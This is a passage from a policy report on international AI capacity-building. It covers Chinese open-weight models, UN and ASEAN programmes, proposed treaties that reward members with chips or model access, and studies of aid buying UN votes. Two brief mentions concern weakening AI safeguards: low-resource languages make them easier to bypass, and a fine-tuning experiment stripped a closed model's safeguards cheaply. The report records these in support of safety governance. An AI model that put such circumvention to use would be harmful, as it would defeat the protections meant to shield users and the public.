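Chinese companies publish many of their best models as open weights, meaning that anyone can download the models, run them on their own computers and alter them. Participants in the Brookings discussion thought that China had done more capacity-building through these releases than through diplomacy. At the Geneva conference, Chinese officials and executives promoted free models to ministers from countries such as Pakistan and Zambia, while the heads of the leading American AI companies did not attend.

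| Offer | Who can have it | Can the provider take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| American models used over the internet | Customers that Washington allows | Yes, within hours |
| Pax Silica's shipping platform | Panama first, then other members | Probably, by closing an account |
| Chinese open-weight models | Anyone with computers to run them | No, once downloaded |
| Chinese training places | Developing countries | Only places not yet used |

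Open models are generous offers, but they do little to hold a group of states together, since a country could download one and ignore WAICO without losing anything. Access to American AI could give a partner a strong reason to keep cooperating, but only if the partner trusts that good behaviour will keep the access open, and the June controls penalised partners that had done nothing wrong.

The contrast is less sharp over several years. A downloaded model goes out of date quickly, so a government that wants next year's model depends on a Chinese company's decision to publish it. Some participants in the Brookings discussion saw Chinese companies becoming less open under commercial pressure and releasing models in stages. A country also needs chips and data centres to run a large model, and the United States has far more of both than China. The UN's scientific panel on AI found that the United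 States holds about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, compared with 15 percent for China.

### What each government says about the other

Each government warns other countries about depending on its rival. A State Department spokesperson told Capelouto that Chinese offers begin as partnership but lead to dependence on Chinese infrastructure and poor technical standards. China points to the American controls. Xi said that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country" and asked other countries to oppose putting one country's security above everyone else's.

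The American warning has some precedent. Chinese companies spent more than a decade building telecommunications networks across the developing world, and they helped write UN standards on facial recognition that many developing countries then adopted. WAICO's plan to align technical standards could have a similar effect in AI. A country that buys equipment to one standard finds it expensive to switch, even if nobody threatens it. But Chinese influence does not make a standard bad, since China also led the drafting of UN rules for automated driving that every major car-making power supported.

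Chinese developers don't disclose their models' training data, and some of the models give Beijing's view on sensitive subjects. Capelouto gives the example of an economic agency that asks an assistant built on DeepSeek about semiconductor policy and gets answers that reflect China's position on Taiwan. The analyst Samm Sacks replies that the censorship is uneven, and that some models answer questions abroad that they would refuse in China. Because the weights are open, a capable user can also retrain the model. A ministry without machine learning staff probably can't, so this option mainly helps countries that already have technical expertise.

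The American administration wants to share its best technology with allies and chosen partners it trusts. As part of its case, it accuses Chinese companies of copying American models by training their own on those models' answers. Selective sharing is defensible for models with dangerous abilities, but it would be more persuasive if partners knew what they had to do to keep their status. Participants in the Brookings discussion said that some firms already use Chinese models, alone or alongside American ones, where American models are too expensive or too hard to get.

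### Belonging to both

Kenya is the only one of the Network's ten members that is also among the 37 WAICO signatories whose names are known.

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica at the June summit, and three weeks later its deputy prime minister was in Shanghai to sign the WAICO agreement. Neither group required Kazakhstan to give up the other. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev also went to Shanghai and told the conference that WAICO could become a leading institution in global AI (KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). Kazakhstan exports minerals and borders both Russia and China, so it has obvious reasons to stay on good terms with all sides.

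Other governments hedge through the technology they use. Cameroon was a founding signatory of WAICO, but the director of its IT agency told Capelouto that the model it is trying out for civil servants runs on an IBM mainframe. In Tanzania, Chinese companies built the national fibre network with Chinese state loans, but the head of the country's technology commission, Nkundwe Mwasaga, said that the United States leads in AI and China is "just catching up". Mwasaga is developing a national system that local companies can use with models from either country. Tanzania signed the WAICO agreement on 31 July, three days after Capelouto's article appeared. Singapore leads much of the Network's testing but has been willing to build on Chinese models.

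### Alignment or bargaining power

If assistance led to alignment, states that received more of it should move towards the provider and away from its rival. The two big groups look fairly separate, and Kazakhstan may be the only state in both, but most members had chosen a side long before anyone offered AI training. Belarus, Cuba, Iran and Russia would have joined a body without the United States even if they had been offered no training, and Germany and the Netherlands were American allies decades before Pax Silica. States that were not committed to either side, such as Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Kazakhstan and Tanzania, are a better test. Several of them are taking what help they can get from both.

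The ten-state example shows why this behaviour is sensible. A recruit whose skills are useful only inside the agreement gets 4.5 by staying and 4 by leaving. If a rival's free models could replace 1 of the 3 units of value that the skills provide, leaving would be worth 5, and the founders would have to offer at least 0.5 more to keep the recruit. They would have reason to do so once they noticed that the recruit could leave, even if it never threatened to.

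But there is little evidence that any state has won better terms this way. The Pax Silica signatories that asked for reassurance had good reason to want it, but that does not show they received it. Britain recovered its early access to American models by lobbying, and its security institute could not plausibly have threatened to rely on Chinese models instead. The best indirect evidence is that the United States and China keep adding to their offers. The Tech Corps, the Panama platform and Xi's training places all appeared within six months of one another in 2026. Competition between the two governments probably contributed, but each also had domestic companies with products to sell.

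A fairer test of alignment would use decisions that require a state to give something up. When WAICO or a UN body votes on a technical standard, researchers could compare the votes of countries that received many training places with those of similar countries that received few, and check how both groups had voted before 2026. Signing a treaty requires too little of a state to be good evidence of alignment, as the two cybercrime treaties showed.

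Kenya may also come to lose more by belonging to both the Network and WAICO. If other Network members began to withhold sensitive test results from a country that also sits on WAICO's Council, Kenya would lose the benefit of membership that it can't get from published material. Kenya's testers could also help the Network at WAICO in Shanghai. They have seen how badly automated judges mark answers in Kiswahili, which any WAICO working group that takes up evaluation will need to know.

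## United Nations and Southeast Asian AI programmes

Kenya belongs to the Network and has signed the WAICO agreement. It also helped start a third source of AI training, which the United Nations (UN) supports. UN programmes are open to every government, whichever large power it leans towards. So far, both these programmes and the newer AI safety network of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) require almost nothing of the governments that take part.

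### From a resolution to a conference in Geneva

In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, a Chinese proposal for more international cooperation on AI capacity-building. The resolution is a recommendation, so it obliges nobody to help. That September, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding text on digital technology that proposed a scientific panel on AI and a yearly conference. The General Assembly established both in August 2025, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026).

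One argument for working through the UN was that most countries had no part in the alternatives. An advisory body to the UN Secretary-General looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 belonged to none, according to Digital Watch's copy of the body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*.

The panel's forty members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The General Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions (South Centre, 2026), so 72 of the UN's 193 member states did not vote. The panel reviews existing research, and its mandate includes helping to improve capacity-building. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, told reporters that it does not recommend policies, according to Inter Press Service. In its first report, on 1 July 2026, the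 panel warned that safeguards can't keep pace with what AI can do. It also found that American institutions had produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13, according to The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*.

Governments discussed the report in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes the resulting proposal, a "Dialogue of Dialogues" that would link existing AI initiatives without creating a global regulator. Chatham House notes that it can't bind the United States or China, and expects it to be most useful among other countries.

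### Twenty-seven training centres

The UN's capacity-building network grew out of a call by Saudi Arabia and Kenya at a General Assembly session. A government joins by nominating an institution, such as a university. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026) lists the 14 countries that had joined by February 2026. Six are African (Ethiopia, Guinea, Kenya, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and five are Asian (China, India, Kazakhstan, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam). The other three are Brazil, Slovakia, and Trinidad and Tobago. By July there were more than 20, according to UN News (2026). WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports 27 centres in late November. The number of countries may be lower, because Brazil nominated two universities.

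Each centre fills in an "offer sheet" listing the services it can provide to the others. The members have agreed a framework for cooperation and are preparing blueprints for countries that want to set up their own centres. Much of the training they discuss comes from national programmes. India, for instance, offers foreign officials about 10,000 fully funded places a year on nearly 400 courses, only some of which concern AI.

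At a session in India in February, a Saudi official, Abdurrahman Habib, described an online course called Women Elevate. It takes 26 hours, spread over five or six weeks, and leads to a Microsoft certificate in the basics of AI. In one year 6,000 women from 86 countries had finished it, and Kenya had trained more than 300 women in its foreign ministry through a version for public servants. The reported completion rate was 89 percent, but the 6,000 who finished were only 21 percent of the 29,000 who had registered. Both percentages could be right if fewer than 7,000 women had started the course. A 26-hour introduction doesn't prepare anyone to test whether a model would help with a cyberattack.

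*UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) argues that the UN's plans for spreading AI depend on large technology companies for investment, computing power and expertise, and so risk reinforcing the concentration of power that the UN's own panel describes. The Microsoft certificate also illustrates this complaint, but one beginners' course is slight evidence for such a broad charge. If the dependence does develop, governments will depend on the companies, so the UN won't be able to use it to keep anyone in an agreement.

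### Three billion dollars

Guterres also wants a global fund for AI capacity-building, to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. The target is $3 billion, according to UN India. A report he submitted on how to raise the money suggests sources including philanthropic capital, loans on easy terms, computing credits and fellowships (the United Nations published the remarks introducing it). In July he promised to urge the General Assembly to create the fund, but allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) still described it as a proposal in late November. It is unclear how much governments or companies have pledged, if anything.

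If some 130 developing countries shared $3 billion equally, each would get about $23 million, a little over twice the American AI safety institute's 2024 budget. That could pay for a small testing team for several years, but there is no obvious way to judge whether it is the right amount. Treaty deadlines determine how much the ozone fund needs. Governments have no comparable obligations on AI, so no country would miss a target if a donor gave nothing.

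Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, which also makes the timing awkward. Chatham House notes that his successor could give the Global Dialogue less priority but can't abolish it alone, because the General Assembly created it. The fund won't have even that protection until the Assembly creates it.

### The panel's advice on building capacity

On 22 November the panel published a brief on AI capacity-building. Its main finding is that a country can benefit from AI without building a frontier model, one of the most advanced general-purpose systems. The country can instead use existing systems, adapt open models, or build narrower tools for particular tasks. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* reports that such tools have already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture.

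Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports the panel's view that data, and the rules for managing it, have the highest reuse value of any part of an AI system but currently receive the least investment. A country with good local data can adapt an open language model at modest cost, using rented computing power.

The brief also reports that AI systems work worse in many languages that are scarce in their training data, and that users can bypass the safeguards more easily in some of these languages. A government can check this for itself with test questions written with native speakers.

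The panel based the brief on existing research and on examples from different regions, including national training programmes, shared computing and locally made language resources. Such examples show that an approach can work, but not how often it fails, and people who collect them tend to choose successes. The language finding is better supported, because the Network's testers found much the same in their second joint exercise.

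According to Xinhua, the panel also says that countries can avoid many AI risks by building narrow tools and adapting open models, while others ensure that frontier models have effective guardrails. This is reasonable for the risks of systems a country chooses to use, but it doesn't help much against an AI agent that attacks its banks from abroad. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, made a similar point that week, saying that AI risks "don't recognize borders". He cited World Bank figures showing that rich countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

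The panel's advice is mostly good for a poor country. But a state that left an agreement could keep almost all the capacity the advice would build, so building it will do little to keep states in the agreement.

### What governments promise in return

A government can nominate a training centre, send a delegation to the Global Dialogue and enrol its officials in courses without promising to test a model, report an incident or restrain a developer. Wide participation is therefore almost no evidence of commitment to safety, since even a government that dismissed the safety concerns would have good reason to accept free training.

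The UN has begun to discuss a more demanding idea, a shared framework for managing AI risk. Guterres called for talks on it at an AI safety summit that the UN held with Barbados in Bridgetown on 23 November. The framework would include common approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support so that every country can apply it. Gill had said beforehand that "it's not a treaty, it's not regulation". In an interview in Goldberg's *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, he said he also wanted governments to share information about serious incidents and near misses.

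The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which Finland and Norway launched in September 2026, is a somewhat better test of attitudes to safety. Its supporters want companies to accept mandatory testing before release. They also want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards and enable verification. By 20 November, 32 states had signed. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) names some of the early supporters, including Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa, which are among the UN network's first 14 countries. Three of 14 is about one in five, compared with one in six for UN members as a whole. More of the 14 may have signed since, but with so few countries even a larger gap would mean little. Signing also demands little of a state that has no frontier developer to restrain.

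Some politicians at Bridgetown wanted to impose conditions on the companies. The prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency, and said this should be a condition of buying the models. President Emmanuel Macron of France argued that market access should depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, a declaration that 18 leaders and 11 AI executives had signed. The UN's training programmes set no such conditions for companies or governments.

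### The case for starting broad

Supporters of the UN programmes can reply that broad membership has to come first. Guterres says the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body that represents the whole world. Governments are more likely to respect rules they helped to write, and officials need some knowledge of AI to judge whether a proposed rule is sensible. Seydina Moussa Ndiaye of Senegal, a former member of the UN's advisory body, said that providing this knowledge was one purpose of the training network. The panel would supply evidence, the Dialogue would provide a place to talk, and the network would make sure that all countries understood enough to take part.

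The Geneva meeting did bring more countries into discussions on AI. Guterres said that 111 of the countries there had never taken part in one. This can't be literally true, since every UN member could take part in the General Assembly's work on AI in 2024. It is plausible if he meant initiatives outside the UN, because the advisory body had counted 118 countries that belonged to none of the seven initiatives it examined.

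International efforts that began with broad, undemanding agreements have had mixed results. In 1985 governments signed a convention on the ozone layer that dealt mainly with research and sharing information, and two years later they agreed the Montreal Protocol, which set binding limits. In 1992 they signed a climate convention that nearly every country joined, but global emissions kept rising for decades. Since both efforts began with similar agreements, something else must explain the difference, such as the low cost of replacing CFCs.

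The argument for starting broad is therefore a fair defence of the UN programmes, but it remains a prediction about what governments will do later. An early test may come in 2027. At Geneva, Costa Rica suggested agreeing on a technical minimum by then, and Chatham House thinks this could include shared terms, comparable categories of risk and compatible incident reports. The second Dialogue is scheduled for May 2027 in New York, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. If governments agree to report incidents, researchers could check whether countries with training centres report incidents more fully than similar countries without them.

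### The ASEAN AI Safety Network

Southeast Asian governments have set up the ASEAN AI Safety Network. Malaysia made it a priority when it chaired ASEAN in 2025, and the region's leaders adopted the founding declaration in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October. All 11 ASEAN members belong, according to *ASEAN AI Safety Network Regional HQ To Be Established In Kuala Lumpur* (Engku Ab Latif, 2025), which describes the network as a platform for every member state. Membership is therefore even weaker evidence of what an individual government wants than membership of the UN's network, for which each country must at least nominate a centre.

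The network's secretariat is to be in Kuala Lumpur. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said in January 2026 that the network would strengthen cooperation on capacity-building, preparing regulations and safeguards (Free Malaysia Today's *Secretariat for Asean AI Safety Network to be based in KL* (2026)). The network is meant to support the ASEAN bodies that already deal with digital policy by pooling expertise and spreading good practice, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. It can also work with companies, universities and governments outside the region.

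It is hard to establish how much of this has happened. The Sun (2025) reported that ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, expected the first activities by early 2026. But it is unclear what the network's budget is, who pays for the secretariat, and whether the members have trained anyone or tested a model together. The network is barely a year old and may not have much to report yet.

Another risk is that ASEAN's chair changes every year, and each chair brings its own priorities. Singapore takes over in 2027 and has announced that it will push for wider regional AI adoption and cross-border data flows (Baharudin, 2026). It could also pursue safety, and no ASEAN country is better placed to do so, since Singapore's institute helped lead all three of the Network's joint tests. Sharing its testing guides and software with its neighbours would probably do more for the region's capacity than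 another declaration.

### Malaysia's own institute

Malaysia was to host the regional secretariat before it had finished building its own AI safety institute. In November 2026, Gobind told parliament that the government was still setting up the institute, which would study and test AI risks and develop evaluation methods. An AI Governance Bill would also create a system for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026).

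These plans fit the argument that regional cooperation depends on what each country can do at home. ASEAN can't compare incident reports if its members don't collect any, and it can't run a joint test if only Singapore has people who can run one. Until more members have that expertise, the secretariat can organise workshops and pass on guidance, but it will have few results to share.

Technical capacity also depends on participation. Kenya's testers learned much of what they know by taking part in the Network's exercises. If ASEAN countries waited until each had a complete institute, they would lose that chance to learn. A small joint exercise on Malay or Vietnamese, with Singapore running the models and each country checking its own language, would be a realistic start.

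Southeast Asian governments can also get help without going through the secretariat. In November, Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said that China had agreed to transfer AI technology and provide more training to Malaysia and other ASEAN countries, according to Elbalad News (2026). He said that ASEAN had also discussed closer cooperation on AI and cybersecurity with Australia and South Korea. The secretariat could help members combine these offers and compare what their officials learn. But if it has no money, courses or tests of its own, ministries may find it simpler to deal directly with China, Australia or South Korea.

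## Proposed AI agreements that reward members with technology

The UN and ASEAN programmes require almost nothing from governments in return for help. Since 2023, researchers have designed agreements that would require much more. A state would accept limits on dangerous AI, and the other members would reward it with technology or access to their markets. None of these agreements exists yet, so the case for them rests on reasoning and older treaties.

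### One laboratory for everybody

The most drastic idea is to let only a shared international laboratory build the most powerful models. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) review three versions in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Two set the limit by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In the first, only the Multinational AGI Consortium could use more than 10²⁴ operations. In the second, only the Joint AI Safety Laboratory could use more than 10²³, and nobody could use more than 2.5 × 10²⁵. The third sets the limit by a judgement of risk.

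Member states would give up private development above the threshold and pool their money and researchers in return for a share in the laboratory's work. A state that left would lose its place but keep whatever its scientists had learned.

The numerical limits are out of date. OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). That is twenty times the consortium's limit, so the laboratory would have to take over a business that several companies already run.

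Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty with no exemption for an international laboratory. AI safety institutes would audit every model above a compute threshold, and governments would have to pause any that the institutes found too dangerous. They call benefit-sharing and trade the most promising incentives for such a treaty, but their list of provisions includes neither, nor any penalty for a government that refuses to order a pause. A country without AI developers would get most of the treaty's safety benefits even if it didn't sign.

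### Certified countries and closed markets

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes using trade as the reward. An International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies. To qualify, a country would have to license its large AI developers and data centres and show that it enforces the rules. Certified countries would refuse imports made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. A country that broke the rules or left would lose its certificate and its access to those markets.

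The model is civil aviation, where a UN agency audits how well each state oversees its airlines, and the United States can ban the airlines of a state that falls short. States that fail can get help. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, specialists from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, and the country resolved a serious safety concern.

The AI organization would offer similar help and would monitor companies directly for any government that asked. This service would be cheap for a small country and hard to replace, because an inspection report is of little use once the country has lost its certificate. But a government that relied on it would learn less about testing models than one that did the work itself.

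The ten-state example shows how closing markets to outsiders could keep members in. Assume that an outsider loses 0.5 a year for each member that closes its market to it, and that members lose nothing by doing so. Without that loss, a state would gain 2.5 by leaving a coalition of five or more. A state would therefore stay in a coalition of ten, because leaving would close nine markets to it, worth 4.5, but it would leave a coalition of five, where it would lose only four markets, worth 2. Outsiders join without payment once the coalition has six members, but something else has to bring it from four members to six.

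The coalition can also unravel. If five of the ten members left together, a sixth would do better by following them, and the coalition would be back to four. Trager and colleagues see this danger in the stronger version of their plan, which requires a country to write the trade restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. The restrictions then apply by default, and a government has to spend political effort to avoid imposing them. But if a few big markets left, many others could follow.

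Enforcement would be harder than in aviation. The import rule would cover a car designed using an AI model trained in an uncertified country, but a customs officer couldn't detect this by inspecting the car. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods.

### An atomic agency for AI, with chips as the reward

Belfield proposes two AI institutions modelled on the nuclear arrangement. An International AI Agency would set safety rules, monitor compliance and help members with skills and computing infrastructure. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, the counterpart to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that followed the agency's rules.

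A state that stopped complying would get no new chips until it complied again. It would keep the chips it had, but these become outdated within months or a few years, so stockpiling wouldn't help much. Access to new chips is therefore a better reward than the nuclear agency's projects, which states outside the treaty can also receive. The arrangement also needs few participants at the start, because companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the crucial steps in making the chips.

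Belfield expects smuggling, resentment from big buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and more tension with China. He argues that American controls already cut China off and that an agreement would at least offer it a way back, but he also thinks the agency would probably start without China. A state that disliked the rules could then turn to Chinese suppliers, and the threat of exclusion would weaken as Chinese chips improved.

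Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, suggests escalating penalties that a similar agency could impose. A first breach would bring closer monitoring and an order to fix the problem. After continued breaches, a state would lose its certification. Serious breaches could lead to export controls and the loss of shared computing power.

The ban on chemical weapons is a discouraging precedent for smaller technology rewards. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the ban, helps members with peaceful chemistry, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency helps its members with radiotherapy. Wasil and colleagues recount that Syria, an OPCW member, used chemical weapons and failed to comply with inspections, and that the OPCW suspended some of its rights. Help with peaceful chemistry probably mattered little to a government fighting for survival. Advanced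 chips would matter more to most states, but perhaps not to one that saw a military advantage in breaking the rules.

### What members could receive

The benefits on offer differ in how dangerous they are and in how much of them a state would keep after leaving.

| Benefit | Does it raise dangerous capability? | Can the provider withdraw it? | Is it useful outside the agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
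| Evaluation skills | Slightly | No | Yes |
| Safety research | Usually little | Only future results | Yes |
| Hosted model access | Yes, but the provider can filter and monitor use | Yes | No, once cut off |
| Cloud computing power | Yes, especially for training | Yes | No, once cut off |
| Chips | Yes | Only future deliveries | Yes, until they are outdated |
| Model weights | Yes, the most | No | Yes |

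Evaluation skills are fairly safe to share, although someone who can elicit a model's strongest hacking abilities for a test could also do so for a crime. People can take these skills abroad, so the government that paid for them may lose them. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there in 2022.

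Safety research makes a poor reward for a different reason. If providers withheld a safety method from a country that broke the rules, that country's models would be more dangerous to everyone else. The United States shares satellite-tracking data even with China for a similar reason, since a collision in orbit endangers everyone. Providers should probably give safety research away unconditionally.

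Hosted access and cloud computing do best on the last two questions. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on what the United States might offer other countries, lists ways to limit the danger. The provider could offer a model one to three generations old, or a narrow one for health care. It could slow the model down, filter its answers or cut off access. It could also supply computing power that runs existing models but can't train new ones.

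Because the benefits are easy to withdraw, the recipient also depends on the provider's continued goodwill, as the American export controls of June 2026 showed. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that had planned around a benefit could end up more vulnerable than if it had never received it. One remedy, which Gomes takes from earlier work on computing power, is a cryptographic lock that requires several parties' signatures before anyone can restrict a chip. No single government could then restrict a partner state's chips, though members could still do so jointly.

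### The best gifts are the most dangerous

A government that wants its own AI industry will prefer model weights and unrestricted computing power to an old chatbot. Safer technology may also be worth little as a reward because companies already sell it. In January 2025, OpenAI offered ChatGPT in all but seven UN member states, by Dennis and colleagues' count. Membership therefore has to bring something cheaper than what is on sale, or something better, which usually means more capable.

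*Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly as it was, from power-sharing, which changes it. A state asked to give up its own advanced AI programme may accept only power-sharing. Sharing technology may also be dangerous, because in some models of AI competition, helping a lagging state catch up can lead it to enter a race it would otherwise have avoided.

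The usual reply is to grade the benefit by risk, and this works for some states. Access to a monitored model and cheap computing power may be enough for a country with no frontier developer, which might otherwise become what Belfield calls a "compute haven" for developers escaping the rules. The same package would hardly persuade China to stop a training run. Graded benefits are therefore likely to work best on states without frontier developers, whose restraint matters least.

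### Promises about other people's property

Private companies own most of the models, data centres and chip designs that governments would promise to members. A government can much more easily forbid a company to sell abroad than make it give something away. This may be why the certification and chip proposals rely heavily on closing markets.

Governments can still buy cloud computing for partner states, and companies may welcome this because it brings them customers. Companies can also make their own commitments. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) mentions the Windfall Clause, a proposed pledge by AI companies to share exceptionally large profits. Money doesn't directly give anyone the knowledge to build a dangerous model, but the payments would have to continue, as with any side payment.

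Companies will also worry that inspectors might learn their training methods. Trager and colleagues would have leading developers inspected by their home governments, which reduces the risk of leaks but requires other members to trust those governments. They add that an international body may still need some secret knowledge to write good standards.

Even when a government controls the benefit, it may not keep its word. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits and inspections in exchange for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018. Inspectors verified that Iran kept complying at first, but it reduced its compliance as American sanctions intensified. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests moving in small, reversible steps and having a third party hold valuable assets that a government would forfeit if it broke the deal. It concedes that both measures might fail to bind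 a country whose AI had become so powerful that the country could break promises with few consequences.

### Slow courses and fast models

The International Atomic Energy Agency took about thirteen years from its founding to agree on its model rules for inspections. States can't take that long to agree on rules for AI. Scholefield and colleagues report that some researchers want to revise compute thresholds every couple of months. Officials who take a two-year course could finish it trained on AI models that are no longer in use.

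This objection defeats the case for one-off training but strengthens the case for continuing support. Chips are a good reward because they go out of date, and so do testing methods. A government whose testers need new methods and new models to practise on every year has a reason to remain a member, as long as the updates are good and outsiders can't get them. The Network would therefore have to reserve something for members, such as places in joint tests. Central monitoring would also spare small countries from keeping up alone.

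### When locking models away backfires

Free open-weight models weaken any agreement that rewards members with access, so members will be tempted to restrict these models, partly for safety and partly to protect the value of membership.

Gomes argues that such restrictions may reduce safety if governments offer no supervised alternative. Most countries can't train advanced models, so open weights are one of the few ways they can get AI that they control. If they lose that option, some users will turn to unofficial copies or to suppliers under weaker rules, where auditors see less. Restricting open weights also doesn't address tampering with closed models. In one experiment, researchers weakened the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model with ten training examples, for less than $0.20.

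The evidence that restriction pushes users out of sight is indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69 percent of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These cases show that people evade controls, but not that limits on open models increase serious misuse, and employees who use prohibited chatbots are very different from terrorists. A company that hosts a closed model can also stop a customer who tampers with it, whereas nobody can recall a downloaded copy. Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks, especially for models with extreme capabilities.

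The paper's preferred solution is to build checks into the chips that run the models. These checks would take years to spread because older chips would stay in use, and a remote off-switch could deter even allied buyers. Subsidised access to monitored cloud computing could be offered sooner. A health ministry could run an open model there at low cost while auditors watched for misuse, and it would lose this access if its government left the agreement.

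## What statistical studies find and how the cases compare

All these proposals assume that governments will change their behaviour to gain or keep a benefit. Economists and political scientists have tested that assumption on data from most of the world's states, usually by asking whether foreign aid buys votes at the United Nations. Related studies count the states that leave international organisations, and the organisations that keep meeting after they have stopped achieving much.

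### A two-year seat on the Security Council

Ten of the 15 seats on the UN Security Council rotate among states that serve two-year terms and can't serve two in a row. A country's vote there gains and loses value on known dates, so the council is a good place to look for vote-buying. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, Kuziemko and Werker (2006) used records of American aid to developing countries from 1946 to 2001 to compare what each country received while on the council with what it received in other years.

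American aid was an estimated 59 percent higher for council members, though the data fit anything from no increase to one of about 150 percent. Aid from UN agencies was 8 percent higher, which is not a statistically significant difference. The timing of American aid is more convincing evidence than either average. Aid was normal in the year before a country's election to the council, rose in the election year, peaked in the second year of the term and then mostly fell back.

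Aid also rose more in years when the council was busy, which Kuziemko and Werker judged by counting New York Times articles about it. Members got nearly 170 percent more aid in the busiest third of years and no extra aid in the quietest third. The contrast is weaker in a version of the analysis that adjusts for national income and has about a quarter fewer observations. In that version, the increase is about 110 percent in busy years and about 40 percent in quiet years, though the quiet-year increase could easily be chance.

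The United States probably paid council members, but it is less clear whether it got anything in return, because Kuziemko and Werker measured aid, not votes. The extra aid ended soon after a member's term did, which is consistent with a side payment that lasts only while the recipient is useful.

Donors can also pay through an international body. Kuziemko and Werker traced most of the UN increase to UNICEF, the children's agency, where the United States has long had great influence. *Buying Votes and International Organizations*, which covers council votes from 1960 to 2015, argues that Washington uses its own aid when the American public approves of the recipient and loans from the International Monetary Fund when it doesn't. Donors could use a global fund for AI training in the same way.

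### Votes in the General Assembly

Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele (2006), in *Does US Aid Buy UN General Assembly Votes?*, come closer to measuring alignment by looking at how recipients voted. Using data on 143 countries from 1973 to 2002, they found strong evidence that American aid bought votes. The effect came mainly from grants and general budget support. Budget support is money that a finance ministry can spend on almost anything, so it is very different from a course on testing AI models.

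They found no comparable pattern for the other G7 donors. Those donors include Britain, Canada, France and Japan, which all belong to the Network. If their ordinary aid didn't change how recipients voted, they have little reason to expect a few secondments to do so.

The American result may partly reflect votes attracting aid, rather than aid attracting votes. Kamanga (2025), in *Diplomatic Leverage and Political Signaling*, studied 93 developing countries, treating their votes as a way of getting aid, and found that voting with the United States was associated with larger aid commitments. Rose (2018), in *Linking US Foreign Aid to UN Votes*, points out that the size of the link also depends on which votes a researcher counts. And most General Assembly resolutions are not binding, so a government gives up very little by trading its vote for aid.

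Aid may also work more slowly, by improving the donor's reputation. The political scientist Matthew Winters reviews the research in Good Authority's *Ending U.S. foreign aid hurts far more than aid programs* (2025). In one study, doubling American spending on HIV treatment was associated with a 20 percent increase in the ratio of people who approved of the United States to those who disapproved. After an earthquake in northern Pakistan, people near the fault line, where foreign help was concentrated, were 30 percentage points more likely to trust foreigners, and the difference lasted at least four years.

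But people who come to like a donor more may not side with it on policy. Winters and colleagues told some people in Bangladesh that the United States had funded a network of local health clinics. These people thought better of the United States, but they were not significantly more willing to take pro-American positions on policy.

### The American aid cuts of 2025

In January 2025 the Trump administration froze American foreign aid. By March it had ended 86 percent of the awards from USAID, the main aid agency, and 41 percent of those from the State Department, worth about $80.5 billion in total, according to the Global Democracy Coalition's *When Aid Fades* (2025). Pew Research Center's *What do people in middle-income countries think about cuts to U.S. humanitarian* (2026) covers 16 countries whose combined American aid fell from more than $5 billion in the 2024 budget year to just over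 $500 million in 2026. Each lost more than three quarters of its American aid.

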